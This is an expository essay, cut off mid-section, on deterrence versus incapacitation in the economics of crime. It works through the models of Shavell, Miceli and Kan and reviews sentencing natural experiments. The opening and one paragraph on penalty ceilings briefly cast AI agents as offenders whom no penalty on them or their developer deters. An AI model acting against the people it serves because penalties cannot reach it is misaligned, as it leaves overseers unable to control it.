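# Incapacitation versus deterrence when no feasible penalty outweighs the gain

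## What deterrence and incapacitation are, and when penalties fall short

Deterrence and incapacitation are two of the ways a legal system can reduce offending. Deterrence discourages people from committing an offence by threatening a penalty that, given the chance of suffering it, outweighs the gain. Incapacitation removes the ability or opportunity to offend, whatever the person wants. Prison does both, since the threat of a sentence deters people outside and confinement restrains the person inside, so the two are easily confused. The difference matters when an offence is worth more to the offender than avoiding the largest penalty anyone can impose, because deterrence then fails but incapacitation can still work. Courts have long met this problem with individual criminals and companies. It now also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on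 other systems, for instance by running code or sending messages.

Incapacitation covers much more than prison. The legal economist Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, defines it as barring a party from an activity through which it could do the harm. His examples are revoking a driver's licence and closing a restaurant that might serve spoiled food. Revoking the licence is a partial disabling, because it removes the capacity used for the offence and leaves the driver's other freedoms intact. Prison takes away nearly everything, but an inmate can still hurt other inmates and the guards, as the philosopher Sverdlik (2022) points out in *Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism*.

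A restriction can also completely stop the person it targets from offending and still prevent little crime. If the police lock up car thieves while the demand for stolen cars stays the same, new thieves may take their place, which economists call replacement. In displacement, the same offender switches to another target or method when the first is blocked.

Rehabilitation and specific deterrence are two other effects of punishment. Rehabilitation lowers a person's propensity to offend, through education or drug treatment for example, but leaves the person free and able to offend. Specific deterrence, which Shavell calls individual deterrence, is a punished offender's increased fear of being punished again. General deterrence is the effect of the threat on people who have not been punished. Shavell doubts that specific deterrence occurs among well-informed, calculating people. A driver who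 knows that speeding carries a 30 percent chance of a $100 ticket faces the same odds whether or not he got a ticket last year. Punishment changes his later behaviour only if it teaches him something, for instance that the police catch more people than he thought.

Deterrence works only if the person knows about the penalty and weighs it, and if somebody can impose it. A fine cannot be collected from a person without money, and a dying person cannot serve a long sentence. Sverdlik adds that deterrence can also fail with offenders who are not rational and with fanatics who may not respond to any threat. Incapacitation requires none of these conditions.

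### The deterrence condition

Write *b* for the gain, that is, what the offence is worth to the offender. Write *p* for the probability of capture and punishment, and *S* for the size of the penalty, measured in the same units as the gain. The expected penalty is *p* multiplied by *S*. An offender who keeps the gain whatever happens will compare the two, and the threat deters only if

*pS* ≥ *b*.

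Suppose the penalty ceiling, the largest penalty anyone can impose, is 4. Deterring an offence with a gain of 2 then requires a detection probability of at least 2/4, or 0.5. For a gain of 10, the required probability would be 10/4, or 2.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even certain punishment would leave the offender 6 ahead, which makes the offender undeterrable.

Shavell has a similar example, in which the offender gains 200, the harshest available prison sentence is equivalent to a loss of 100 for the offender, and the act does harm of 1,000. He concludes that, as far as deterrence goes, the state should not punish this person at all, because prison is expensive and the threat of it has achieved nothing. This follows from his premises, but they leave out any harm that prison might prevent by confining the offender. The argument also requires a court that can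 recognise undeterrable offenders. Shavell then considers a case in which the court cannot. One group gains 40 from an act, another gains 70, the act does harm of 100, and the maximum penalty is 50. A penalty of 40 deters the first group, and if that group is large enough, the policy is worth its cost even though the second group, which no available penalty would deter, still offends and goes to prison.

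An undeterrable offender is different from one whom the authorities rarely catch. Shavell describes a firm with assets of $100,000 that can save $10,000 by leaving out a precaution, and so cause $25,000 of pollution. The authorities would trace the pollution to the firm only 5 percent of the time, so the expected penalty can be at most $5,000, and the firm pollutes. More inspectors could solve this problem, because doubling the detection rate to 10 percent would raise the maximum expected penalty to $10,000, which equals the gain. But they could not deter an offender who gains 10 when the highest feasible penalty is 4, even if they caught every offense.

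The condition assumes that offenders treat a risky penalty as equal to its average, but many do not. People who dislike risk fear a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 fine more than a 40 percent chance of a $500 fine, although the average is $200 in both cases. The opposite may be true of prison. If the stigma and brutality of the first year are the worst part, doubling a sentence less than doubles the loss to the offender. *S* is that loss, not the length of the sentence, and *p* is the offender's own estimate of the risk.

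### When capture takes back the gain

So far the offender has kept the gain even after capture. Suppose instead that capture strips it away and the penalty comes on top. The offender then enjoys *b* with probability 1 − *p* and suffers *S* with probability *p*, for an average payoff of (1 − *p*)*b* − *pS*. That is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *S*).

For a gain of 10 and a ceiling of 4, the required probability is 10/14, or 0.71. Once the gain can be recovered, an offender whom certain punishment could not deter can be deterred by a detection rate that some police forces and auditors might reach for some offences. For a gain of 1,000, the required probability is 0.996. Any finite gain can be deterred in principle, but large gains require near-certain detection. An offender who stands to gain 1,000 will go ahead if the chance of escape is better than about 1 in 250. Whether a case truly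 has "no feasible penalty" therefore depends on whether anyone can recover the gain and, if so, how reliably they catch the offender.

Recovery alone is a weak deterrent. If *S* is zero, the formula requires certain detection. Even then, as Shavell observes, a penalty equal to the gain only barely discourages the act. If a court estimates a $1,000 gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and will commit the act even if it causes $1 million in harm.

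If capture is certain, partial recovery of the gain can deter only if the offender keeps no more than the penalty ceiling. With a ceiling of 4, the authorities would have to recover 60 percent of a gain of 10, and 99.6 percent of a gain of 1,000. Any chance of escape raises both percentages.

Some gains cannot be recovered. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness and eats it. The satisfaction of revenge and the use already made of a stolen secret are also unrecoverable. Polinsky and Shavell assume throughout that the gain is not available to pay the fine, though they concede that this assumption does not fit in many circumstances. This simplification matters a great deal here because it determines whether a gain of 10 can be deterred.

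The older literature did take recovery into account. Beccaria wrote in *Essay on Crimes and Punishments* that a punishment has its intended effect if its evil exceeds the good expected from the crime, counting both the certainty of punishment and the loss of the expected advantage. The same fraction appears in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) for a different reason, which is that a long sentence also deprives the offender of the gains from later crimes.

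### What sets the ceiling

A person's wealth and lifespan limit how severely they can be punished. Polinsky and Shavell take the maximum fine to be everything the person owns in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), and the maximum sentence to be life imprisonment in their 2005 survey. The maximum total penalty is the sum of the two. Economists generally advise imposing the largest possible fine before adding prison, because a fine transfers money while prison uses it up. Fines alone will hardly deter someone with only a few hundred dollars from even modestly profitable offences. Old age or illness shortens the longest sentence a person can serve.

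The law usually stops well short of these limits. One reason is proportionality, the principle that a punishment should not exceed what the offence warrants. Beccaria called any severity beyond what outweighs the gain "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical", but that rule alone would let penalties rise with gains. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's idea of marginal deterrence sets a tighter limit. *Whom Should We Punish, and How?* (Hylton, 2018) explains it with the example of a purse snatcher. If purse snatching and murder both carry the death penalty, the thief may as well kill the victim to make the theft easier. The law therefore has to reserve its worst penalty for the worst offences and punish all others less severely, however profitable they are.

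Beccaria had another reason to doubt that harsher penalties increase the maximum deterrent effect for long. He thought people grow used to cruelty, so that after a hundred years of cruel punishments the breaking wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. This is a conjecture about psychology, and Hylton finds the mechanism unclear. If it is right, a legislature gains less deterrence each time it makes penalties harsher.

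The most a firm can pay is usually limited by its assets. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a fine larger than the firm's assets goes partly unpaid. If Shavell's polluter had a 5 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $500,000, five times the firm's assets, for the expected penalty to equal the $25,000 of harm. Regulators can sometimes avoid this problem by penalising the dangerous act without waiting for harm. If an act causes $1,000 of harm one time in ten, a penalty imposed only when harm occurs has to be $1,000, but a penalty imposed for every such act can be $100, which far more offenders can pay.

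An AI agent has little or nothing to lose, because it has no savings to fine or years of freedom to take away. A penalty on its developer (the company that trains the model), or on whichever company runs it, threatens a different party, which has its own gain and its own limit on how much it can be penalized. A fine may be large enough to change what the company does and still give the agent no reason to act differently.

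### Restriction before and after an offence

Deterrence works through a threat, which gives someone a reason to behave only if punishment follows an offence and does not follow otherwise. Incapacitation does not require an offence, because its usual test depends only on the future. That test, the incapacitation condition, is whether the harm prevented by restricting someone exceeds the cost of the restriction.

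Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that, as a matter of logic, this reasoning might justify jailing a person who has committed no crime, if dangerousness could be predicted accurately. But they give practical reasons to wait for a harmful act. Such an act is often the best available evidence of what someone will do next, and requiring one makes it harder for a government to abuse the power. Restricting people who have committed no offence also carries a greater risk of false positives, in which people who would never have offended are restricted as dangerous. Milder restrictions of this kind are nevertheless common. For example, people may not drive alone on a public road until they pass a test, and few regard that as a punishment.

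### From Beccaria to Becker

Economists were late to study incapacitation. Beccaria, an Italian philosopher writing in the 1760s, held that the purpose of punishment is to stop the criminal from doing further injury and to prevent others from doing the same. The first aim could have led him to a theory of incapacitation, but he developed the second. In 1789, Bentham added a psychology in which people weigh pleasures against pains, taking into account how likely and how distant each is. Sverdlik notes that Bentham recognised the value of incapacitation and reform but followed Beccaria in concentrating on deterrence.

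Economists then almost entirely neglected the subject until 1968, when Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected benefit is greater than the benefit of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Becker claimed that his measure of social loss included the traditional aims of vengeance, deterrence, compensation and rehabilitation as special cases, but he did not list incapacitation.

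Becker also changed the purpose of penalties. According to Hylton, Beccaria and Bentham wanted to remove the gain from crime, whereas Becker wanted offenders to bear the costs their acts impose on society. A railway that has to pay for its accidents, for example, will cut some services and keep those worth more than the harm they do. This approach suits activities that are useful on the whole, and it makes a penalty resemble a price. Shavell warns against taking that comparison too far. Detection is expensive and penalties have limits, so an offender's willingness to risk punishment is poor evidence that the act was worth the harm it did.

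Incapacitation was also neglected for a technical reason. In a model where each person decides only once whether to offend, prison has no later offence to prevent, so incapacitation cannot affect the results, however important it is in practice. It appears as soon as people make the decision more than once. Yet when Polinsky and Shavell surveyed the field thirty years after Becker, they did not reach incapacitation until the sixteenth of seventeen sections. In 2014 Shavell could name only three theoretical articles on incapacitation, including one of his own, that bore directly on the article he was writing.

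## Economic models of when to incapacitate

Shavell's *A Model of Optimal Incapacitation* (1987) leaves out deterrence. He takes the number of crimes as given and asks what the state should do with an offender it has already caught. As Miceli (2009) explains in *Deterrence and Incapacitation Models of Criminal Punishment*, the state should detain the offender for as long as the harm he would do if free exceeds the cost of holding him over the same period, and then release him.

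Suppose an offender, if free, would do $60,000 of harm in the first year and $2,000 less each year after that, because people commit fewer crimes as they age. If prison costs $40,000 a year, the state should hold him for ten years. If the harm stayed at $60,000 a year, the state should never release him, and if it started at $30,000, the state should release him immediately. The chance of catching offenders does not affect these answers, because whether one offender is worth holding does not depend on what happens to the others.

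That independence comes from treating the crime rate as fixed. In practice, if the police released everyone whose detention cost more than it saved, other people would notice and some of them would offend. Miceli complains that the 1987 model doesn't explain why offenders commit crimes. The model therefore suits people whom threats cannot influence at all, and a state can't use it to decide when to threaten and when to confine.

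### Threat and confinement in one model

Shavell combined deterrence and incapacitation in a model that he circulated in 2014 and published in 2015. People live for two periods, young and then old. At the start of each period, everyone who is not in prison decides whether to commit a crime. A crime gives the offender a gain of *b* and does harm of *h*, which Shavell assumes is greater than *b*. The police catch an offender with probability *p*, at a cost to the state of *c*(*p*) per period, which rises with *p*. They never arrest an innocent person, and never solve a crime after the period in which it took place. Each period in prison causes the inmate disutility *d* and costs the state *k*. A court can sentence a young offender to zero, one or two periods in prison, where two is a life sentence, and an old offender to zero or one.

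A sentence begins in the same period as the crime, and the offender keeps the gain. A one-period sentence prevents no crimes, because it starts after the crime and ends before the offender's next opportunity. Only a life sentence for a young offender prevents a crime, the one he would have committed when old.

The state tries to minimise the total of three costs: *h* − *b* for every crime, *d* + *k* for every period that anyone spends in prison, and *c*(*p*) for the police. A life sentence costs 2(*d* + *k*). If the offender would otherwise have committed an unpunished crime in old age, the sentence prevents a net loss of *h* − *b*. Confining him is worthwhile when

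2(*d* + *k*) < *h* − *b*.

This is the incapacitation condition in Shavell's model. It is stricter than the 1987 rule because the state pays for two periods of prison to prevent one crime. It also assumes that no other offender replaces the one in prison, since replacement would shrink the benefit on the right-hand side.

Whether a threat works depends on how much a person has to lose. An old person can lose only one period of freedom, so prison deters him if the expected loss, *pd*, is at least the gain from offending, *b*. This requires a detection rate of at least *b*/*d*. A young person facing a life sentence would lose two periods of freedom and whatever he would have gained by offending when old. If the state leaves old offenders unpunished, that gain is *b*, so the threat deters him if *p*(2*d* + *b*) is at least *b*, which requires a detection rate of at least *b*/(2*d* + *b*).

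In Shavell's example, an offender gains 10 from a crime, and each period in prison imposes a disutility of 20 on the offender and a cost of 5 on the state. The police must catch half of all offenders to deter the old, but only a fifth to deter the young. A life sentence has a social cost of 50, so it fails the test when harm is 40, because it prevents a net loss of only 30, and passes when harm is 100, because it prevents a net loss of 90. The table gives the lowest social cost the state can achieve per person over a lifetime, excluding police spending.

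| Detection rate | Effect of the best available threat | Cost when *h* = 40 | Cost when *h* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Deters nobody | 60 | 180 − 40*p* |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.5 | Deters the young only | 30 | 90 |
| 0.5 or more | Deters everyone | 0 | 0 |

When the detection rate is below 0.2, everyone offends twice unless imprisoned. If the harm is 40, the state should punish nobody, because prison would cost 50 for every 30 it saved. If the harm is 100, the state should imprison every young offender it catches for life. Each capture then saves 90 and costs 50, which reduces the total loss by 40 from the 180 it would be without prison. When the detection rate is between 0.2 and 0.5, the threat of life imprisonment deters the young, so the prisons are empty. The old still offend and go unpunished, because a one-period sentence would not deter them and they have no later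 crimes for prison to prevent.

Leaving the old unpunished also strengthens the threat to the young. If the old risked prison, then at a detection rate of exactly 0.2 an old person would expect to gain only 6 from crime, which is the gain of 10 minus a one in five chance of losing 20. A young person would then have less to lose from a life sentence. His expected loss would be 0.2 × (40 + 6), or 9.2, which is less than the gain of 10, so he would offend.

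### Confining people whom a threat could stop

Shavell's main conclusion is that a state may do best to incapacitate people it could have deterred. In the model, raising the detection rate from zero to 0.19 deters nobody, but one more percentage point deters all the young. Incapacitation has no such threshold. When the harm is 100, every capture is worth 40, whether the police catch one offender in a hundred or one in six. If detection becomes very expensive before it reaches the deterrence threshold, the state can stop short and still benefit from incapacitating the offenders it catches.

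Shavell supplies costs that produce this result. Catching 10 percent of offenders costs 1, catching 20 percent costs 88 and catching 50 percent costs 179. Adding the costs of crime and prison brings the totals to 177, 178 and 179, compared with 180 if there is no enforcement. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch 10 percent of offenders and imprison them for life, although catching 20 percent would have deterred them from offending when young.

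Incapacitation comes out ahead by only one unit in 177, and Shavell chose the detection costs to produce that margin. Extra detection costs 87 times as much above a detection rate of 10 percent as below it. If catching 20 percent cost 80 instead of 88, the total at that rate would be 170 and the state should deter the young. If catching 50 percent cost 160, the state should deter everyone. The example proves that incapacitation can be the better choice for deterrable people, but it doesn't show how often police forces face detection costs that rise so sharply.

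When the harm is only 40, the state chooses between deterring people and leaving them alone. Catching 20 percent deters only the young, while catching 50 percent deters everyone. If these cost 20 and 40, enforcement and the remaining crime cost a total of 50 and 40, compared with 60 for doing nothing, so full deterrence is best. If catching 50 percent costs 70 instead, the state should deter only the young. If catching 20 percent also costs 35 instead of 20, both kinds of deterrence cost more than the crimes they prevent, so the state should do nothing.

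The sharp threshold also depends on everyone having the same gain. If gains differed, even a low detection rate would deter those who gain least. Shavell considers this extension. If the state can observe each person's gain, it can use threats against those who can be deterred and apply the incapacitation condition to the others. If it can't, some threats will fail, and the state will often imprison people whose confinement costs more than it saves.

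Shavell shows that once the harm is high enough, complete deterrence is always the best policy for people whom a threat can stop. Suppose the harm rises to 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same. Catching and confining one offender in ten leaves a total cost of 1,887, because every young person still commits a crime and nine in ten go on to commit another. Catching half deters everyone, and the total cost is still 179.

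### When the gain exceeds a life sentence

Shavell classes an offender as undeterrable if the gain from the crime, *b*, exceeds 2*d*, the burden of a life sentence to the offender. He concludes that the state should then imprison the young offenders it catches for life if the incapacitation condition holds, and punish nobody if it fails.

As an example, with numbers that are not Shavell's, suppose the gain is 50, the disutility of prison is 20 per period, the state's cost is 5 per period and the harm is 200. A life sentence gives the offender a disutility of 40, which is less than the gain. Including the state's cost, the sentence imposes a social loss of 50 but prevents a net loss of 150 (harm minus gain), so each capture yields a net benefit of 100. Without any arrests, each person causes a net loss of 300 over a lifetime. Arrests reduce that to 300 − 100*p*, before the cost of the police.

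Incapacitation passes the test comfortably in this case but prevents little of the damage. A state that catches one young offender in ten reduces the loss from 300 to 290. One that catches half reduces it to 250, so five-sixths of the loss remains even though every convict is in prison for life. The first offence always happens because the state can confine someone only after catching him committing a crime. If a single offence could do irreparable harm, the state would have to restrict people before they offended, which would require predicting who would offend.

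Shavell's label also needs correcting. By his own formula, a young offender weighs the gain of 50 against losing 40 in prison and the 50 he would have gained from a later crime. The threat deters him if the police catch at least 56 percent of offenders (50/90). The net benefit of 100 per capture applies only below that rate, because above it the young stop offending and the loss falls to 150, all from crimes by the old. Nothing in the model can deter an old offender with a gain of 50, because he loses only 20 in prison and has no later crimes to give up.

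### Can the loss of future crimes deter by itself?

In that example, the prospect of losing later gains made an ineffective threat effective. Incapacitation might therefore deter without hurting anyone. Even a painless restriction would take away the offender's future opportunities, and someone who offends often would seem to have a lot to lose.

In Shavell's two-period model, that loss is not enough to deter crime. If *d* is zero, a young person facing a life sentence weighs a certain gain of *b* against the probability *p* of losing another gain of *b*, so he offends unless capture is certain. A longer career puts more crimes at stake, but this does not strengthen the threat for anyone who discounts the future even slightly.

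Suppose an offender can gain *b* in every period, without end. He values a gain in the next period at *δ* times the same gain today, where the discount factor *δ* is less than 1. Each time he offends, there is a probability *p* that the authorities catch him and permanently end his offending, with no other penalty. Write *V* for the value to him of being free to offend. It consists of today's gain plus the discounted value of still being free tomorrow:

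*V* = *b* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = *b*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)).

If he offends today, he gains *b* and runs a risk *p* of losing *δV*. Offending pays if

*b* > *pδV*.

Substituting for *V* and simplifying gives 1 − *δ* + *pδ* > *pδ*. The terms in *p* cancel, leaving *δ* < 1. Offending is therefore worthwhile for every discount factor below 1, regardless of the chance of capture or the size of the gain.

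With a gain of 10, a detection rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, freedom to offend is worth 18.2 and the expected loss from offending today is 8.2. For a more patient offender with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is 9.8. The loss approaches the gain of 10 as patience increases but never reaches it. This offender values freedom only because he can use it to offend. Holding back today to protect tomorrow's crime merely delays his offending, because he will face the same choice tomorrow.

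This result depends on the opportunities staying the same size. An offender who expects a gain of 1,000 in the next period, worth 900 to him today, has a good reason to give up a gain of 10 now, since a 50 percent chance of losing the future gain is an expected loss of 450. The threat of incapacitation can make such a person behave well until the large opportunity arrives.

Miceli (2009), in *Deterred or Detained?*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. In it, offenders live forever, return to crime after each sentence and have no lawful earnings to lose. A longer sentence reduces the expected value of a life of crime because offenders spend more time in prison and have less time to offend. Yet the smallest gain that makes crime worthwhile depends only on how much offenders suffer in prison. If they didn't suffer there at all, any gain above zero would make crime worthwhile.

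Lawful earnings change the answer, because a person receives them without offending. Suppose he earns *w* in each period he is free, whether or not he commits crimes, and capture ends those earnings for good. A law-abiding life is then worth *w*/(1 − *δ*), and offending pays only if

*b* > *pδw*/(1 − *δ*).

With a gain of 10, a detection rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a wage of about 2.2 per period is enough to deter a potential offender, because if caught he would lose it in every later period. For a gain of 1,000, the wage would have to be about 222. Whether the threat of losing freedom deters someone therefore depends on how much he values that freedom apart from crime.

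Discounting also weakens the threat of ordinary prison sentences. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, calculate that for someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, extending a sentence from five years to ten adds only 62 percent to its disutility. They note that many criminologists believe criminals think less about the future than other people do. At a discount rate of 25 percent, if each year in prison has a disutility of 10, a ten-year sentence has a total disutility of about 45. By the same formula, even an endless sentence would reach only 50, which limits how large a penalty longer sentences can impose on this person.

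Incapacitation can prevent crime even when the offender gives little weight to the future. The tenth year of a sentence prevents the crimes he would have committed in that year, whether or not he considered that year when he offended.

### If offenders could pay any fine

Fines are much cheaper for society than prison. Miceli finds that a state that could impose fines of any size would have no use for prison, either to deter or to incapacitate.

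If a crime does $500 of harm and the offender has a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine of $1,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, so people offend only if they gain more than $500. In the standard economic model, such crimes are "efficient" because the offender gains more than the victim loses. Locking up these offenders would cost money and prevent further efficient crimes. Economists have used the same logic to argue against harsher penalties for repeat offenders, which Miceli compares to charging repeat customers a higher price.

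The conclusion no longer holds once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. In another of Miceli's examples, the state wants to deter everyone who would gain less than $4,000. Because it again catches only half of all offenders, the penalty has to be as bad for the offender as losing $8,000. He has only $2,000, and each month in prison is as bad for him as losing $500, so the court takes the $2,000 and adds a year in prison.

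That calculation concerns deterrence only. When Miceli includes incapacitation in a model where prison is the only punishment, the best sentence becomes longer if the people who still offend do more harm on average than they gain, because confining them prevents a net loss. If they gain more on average than the harm they do, the best sentence becomes shorter, because the model counts their crimes as a net benefit that confinement would prevent.

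Few people would accept the second recommendation, which follows from treating the offender's gain as a benefit to society. The finding about unlimited fines holds even if illicit gains count for nothing. A state with no limit on fines could set the fine above the largest possible gain divided by the chance of capture. Nobody who responded to penalties would offend, and prison would again have no purpose. For rational offenders, then, incapacitation has a role only because the state can take only a limited amount from them.

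### Disabling one capacity instead of the whole person

The incapacitation condition often fails because prison is so costly. Kan (1996), in *Corporal Punishments and Optimal Incapacitation*, extends Shavell's 1987 analysis to narrower measures. Kan assumes that some crimes involve only one "undeterrable organ", and argues that prison cannot be the best response to them because it also disables the organs that the offender uses for productive work. A better measure would temporarily disable only the organ involved in the crime. If such measures existed, Kan argues, states could permanently abolish the death penalty and cruel corporal punishments without building more jails or lengthening sentences.

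Kan writes about organs, but the reasoning applies to any capacity that can be removed on its own, such as permission to drive or access to a bank account. In Shavell's example with harm of 40, a life sentence costs 50 to prevent a net loss of 30. Suppose that a narrower restriction costs 10 in total and prevents the second crime four times out of five. It would prevent an average net loss of 24, which is more than its cost, so it would be worth imposing even though prison is not. It would break even if it prevented the crime only one time in three.

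When the harm is 100, prison is worth 40 per capture and the narrower restriction is worth 62. Prison is better only if the restriction fails more than 44 percent of the time. Displacement could cause a failure rate that high. The authorities also have to know which capacity the offender would use, since a driving ban does little to stop a thief who can take the train.

Partial disabling also deters less, because a milder restriction is a weaker threat. Suppose the offender bears half the cost of the restriction, a loss of 5. Capture would also take away his second gain of 10 with a probability of 0.8, bringing his total expected loss to 13. To deter a young person with a gain of 10, the police would then have to catch 77 percent of offenders, compared with 20 percent when the threat is life imprisonment. A state that replaced prison with driving bans might spend less on each offender but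 have many more offenders.

This drawback disappears when the threat would not have deterred the offender anyway. If the police catch fewer than 56 percent of people like the offender who gains 50 and does harm of 200, neither life imprisonment nor the narrower restriction prevents the first offence. Life imprisonment then yields a net benefit of 100 per capture, and the narrower restriction yields 110. Partial disabling is therefore most attractive for people whom no available penalty would deter, provided that it reliably blocks the offence.

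### Whether the offender's gain should count

Shavell's version of the incapacitation condition subtracts the offender's gain from the harm. This follows a convention in the economics of crime. Polinsky and Shavell define social welfare as the sum of everyone's expected utility, including that of offenders. The convention is easy to defend for some offences, such as speeding to get an injured child to hospital. The gain may well exceed the risk to others, and a penalty severe enough to stop every such driver would do more harm than good. Miceli considers the convention reasonable for speeding and double parking, but less so for violent crime.

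Counting the offender's gain as a social benefit has strange consequences when the gain is large. If a life sentence costs society 50 and the harm is 200, confinement is worthwhile only while the gain is less than 150. Someone who gains 160 does the same harm as someone who gains 50 and is harder to deter, but this rule implies that the state should release him, because his gain reduces the net loss from the crime to 40, which is less than the cost of confinement. If he gained more than 200, the crime would count as an improvement, and the state would have no reason to prevent it even if prevention were free. Shavell excludes this last case by assuming that the harm always exceeds the gain, but offenders who gain between 150 and 200 would still go free even though their crimes cause a net loss.

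Miceli names the economist George Stigler (1970) and Jeffrey Lewin and William Trumbull (*The Social Value of Crime?*, 1990) among those who question whether illicit gains should count at all. Few people would think a murder less bad because the murderer enjoyed it, and legislatures prohibit murder without considering that enjoyment.

Polinsky and Shavell reply that removing the assumption would not change most of their conclusions. The main difference would be that more acts would count as undesirable and the optimal penalties and enforcement efforts would be larger. In their 1999 article, they also allow economists to count some gains and ignore others, and suggest that a rapist's gains might receive no weight. That would avoid the worst results, but somebody would have to decide which gains are legitimate, and the economic model has no criterion for this.

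Their first reply is a fair comment on the theory of fines, but they understate how much changes for offenders whom no feasible penalty can deter. For these offenders, the incapacitation condition is the only remaining test, and a large gain to the offender can reverse its result.

Miceli uses the opposite convention and leaves out the offender's welfare, including his suffering in prison. If the harm he does while free is greater than the cost of holding him, the best sentence for a first offence is life in prison. If the harm is smaller, a limited sentence may still be worthwhile as a deterrent. Miceli thinks the first result best describes the motive for three-strikes laws, under which many American states imprison certain repeat offenders for life. His model does not explain why those laws wait for the third offence.

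A welfare calculation can leave out the offender's gain from the crime and still count their suffering in prison. The table applies three conventions to two offenders, again with a disutility of 20 and a state cost of 5 for each of two periods in prison.

| What counts | Condition for confinement | Gain 10, harm 40 | Gain 160, harm 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and suffering | 2(*d* + *k*) < *h* − *b* | Release (50 > 30) | Release (50 > 40) |
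| Suffering only | 2(*d* + *k*) < *h* | Release (50 > 40) | Confine (50 < 200) |
| Neither | 2*k* < *h* | Confine (10 < 40) | Confine (10 < 200) |

Counting neither the offender's gain nor his suffering in prison gives the harshest policy, because a life sentence then seems to cost only the 10 that the state spends on it. Miceli leaves out the suffering for consistency, but each exclusion needs its own justification, since a state can refuse to count the enjoyment of a crime as a benefit and still count suffering in prison as a harm. Under the middle convention, which counts the suffering but not the gain, the size of the gain determines whether a threat can work, but not whether a restriction is worth imposing.

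## Natural experiments that separate deterrence from incapacitation in prison policy

The economic models take as known how people respond to a threat and how many crimes an offender would commit if free. Researchers have to estimate both from crime records, which is difficult because a longer sentence both strengthens the threat and keeps offenders in prison longer. If a state doubles its sentences for burglary and burglary then falls by 10 percent, the threat may have deterred some burglars, or the state may be holding more of them in prison.

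Crime also affects prison policy, because governments tend to lengthen sentences when crime is rising. In 1996, the economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem by using lawsuits over prison overcrowding, which forced some American states to slow the growth of their prison populations for reasons that had little to do with that year's crime. He found that releasing one prisoner was associated with about 15 more crimes a year, as reported in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009). But a court order that limits the prison population also weakens the threat of prison, so the 15 crimes include some by the people released and some by people who had become less afraid of prison. Only the crimes by released prisoners are relevant to an offender whom no penalty could deter.

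To separate deterrence from incapacitation, researchers need a natural experiment, which is a legal change or accident of timing that exposes similar people to different sentences. They look for changes in the threatened punishment that don't affect who is in prison to measure deterrence, and for changes in who is in prison that leave the threat roughly the same to measure incapacitation.

### Changing the threat but not the prison population

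In June 1982 California voters passed Proposition 8, which lengthened the sentences of repeat offenders convicted of homicide, rape, robbery, residential burglary or assault with a firearm. Kessler and Levitt (1998), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, noticed that such a law keeps nobody in prison longer at first. A robber who would have served three years under the old law and must now serve eight spends the first three years in prison either way. If robbery falls during those years, the threat of the longer sentence must be the reason. They compared the crimes covered by the law with crimes it did not cover, such as larceny and the burglary of non-residential buildings, measuring how each group changed in California relative to the rest of the country.

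Covered crimes fell, but accounts differ on how much. The working paper's abstract gives a drop of more than 10 percent in the first year, relative to the comparison crimes, and of 20 to 40 percent after three years. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime* (1998), gives 8 percent within three years and 20 percent after seven. It attributes roughly half of the total decline to deterrence because that half came before the added prison time began. Drago and colleagues cite the 1999 published version for a 4 percent fall in some crimes.

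The timing is a more serious problem. Kessler and Levitt used crime data from odd-numbered years only. In *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006) added the even years, using monthly figures from the state's nine largest cities, and found that crime had peaked in January 1981, 17 months before the vote. The decline did not speed up after the vote. Because the method depends on crime changing when the law did, the earlier decline undermines most of the original finding. Webster, Doob and Zimring also questioned whether the comparison crimes were similar enough to the covered ones.

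Abrams (2012), in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements*, applied the same reasoning to laws that add prison time for using a gun. States passed these laws in different years, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance change in one state for an effect of the law. He found that gun robberies fell by about 5 percent within three years. David Roodman, who reviewed this research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was not persuaded. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, points out that Abrams examined two kinds of law and two kinds of crime and found a clear effect in only one of the four combinations. When Roodman reanalyzed the data, filling gaps in the records by a different method and doubling the share of the population covered, he could no longer distinguish the fall in gun robberies from a decline already under way.

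### The third strike

California's 1994 three-strikes law threatened a much longer sentence. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strikeable offence but were convicted of a lesser one. If the outcome of a trial is partly luck, the two groups should be alike except for the sentence they faced for another felony. Both groups were free during the comparison, so incapacitation could not explain a difference. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 percent lower among those with two strikes.

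The weakness is that the groups were not quite alike. In Roodman's reanalysis, the people with two strikes averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, against 8.53 for the others. Chance would produce differences this large across all the traits he checked only about 2% of the time. He also found that the reduction was almost entirely in drug arrests, with essentially none in the violent and property crimes that make up the FBI's national crime index. It is hard to see why a threat of life imprisonment would deter drug dealing but not burglary. Roodman's simpler explanation is that the people with two strikes had been less involved with drugs all along, which is consistent with their earlier arrests.

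### Turning eighteen

Courts in Florida, as in most American states, treat offenders as adults from age 18, and adult penalties are harsher. People a week over 18 are otherwise much like people a week under, so Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, followed young people in Florida with an arrest record and looked for a sudden drop in new felony arrests at 18.

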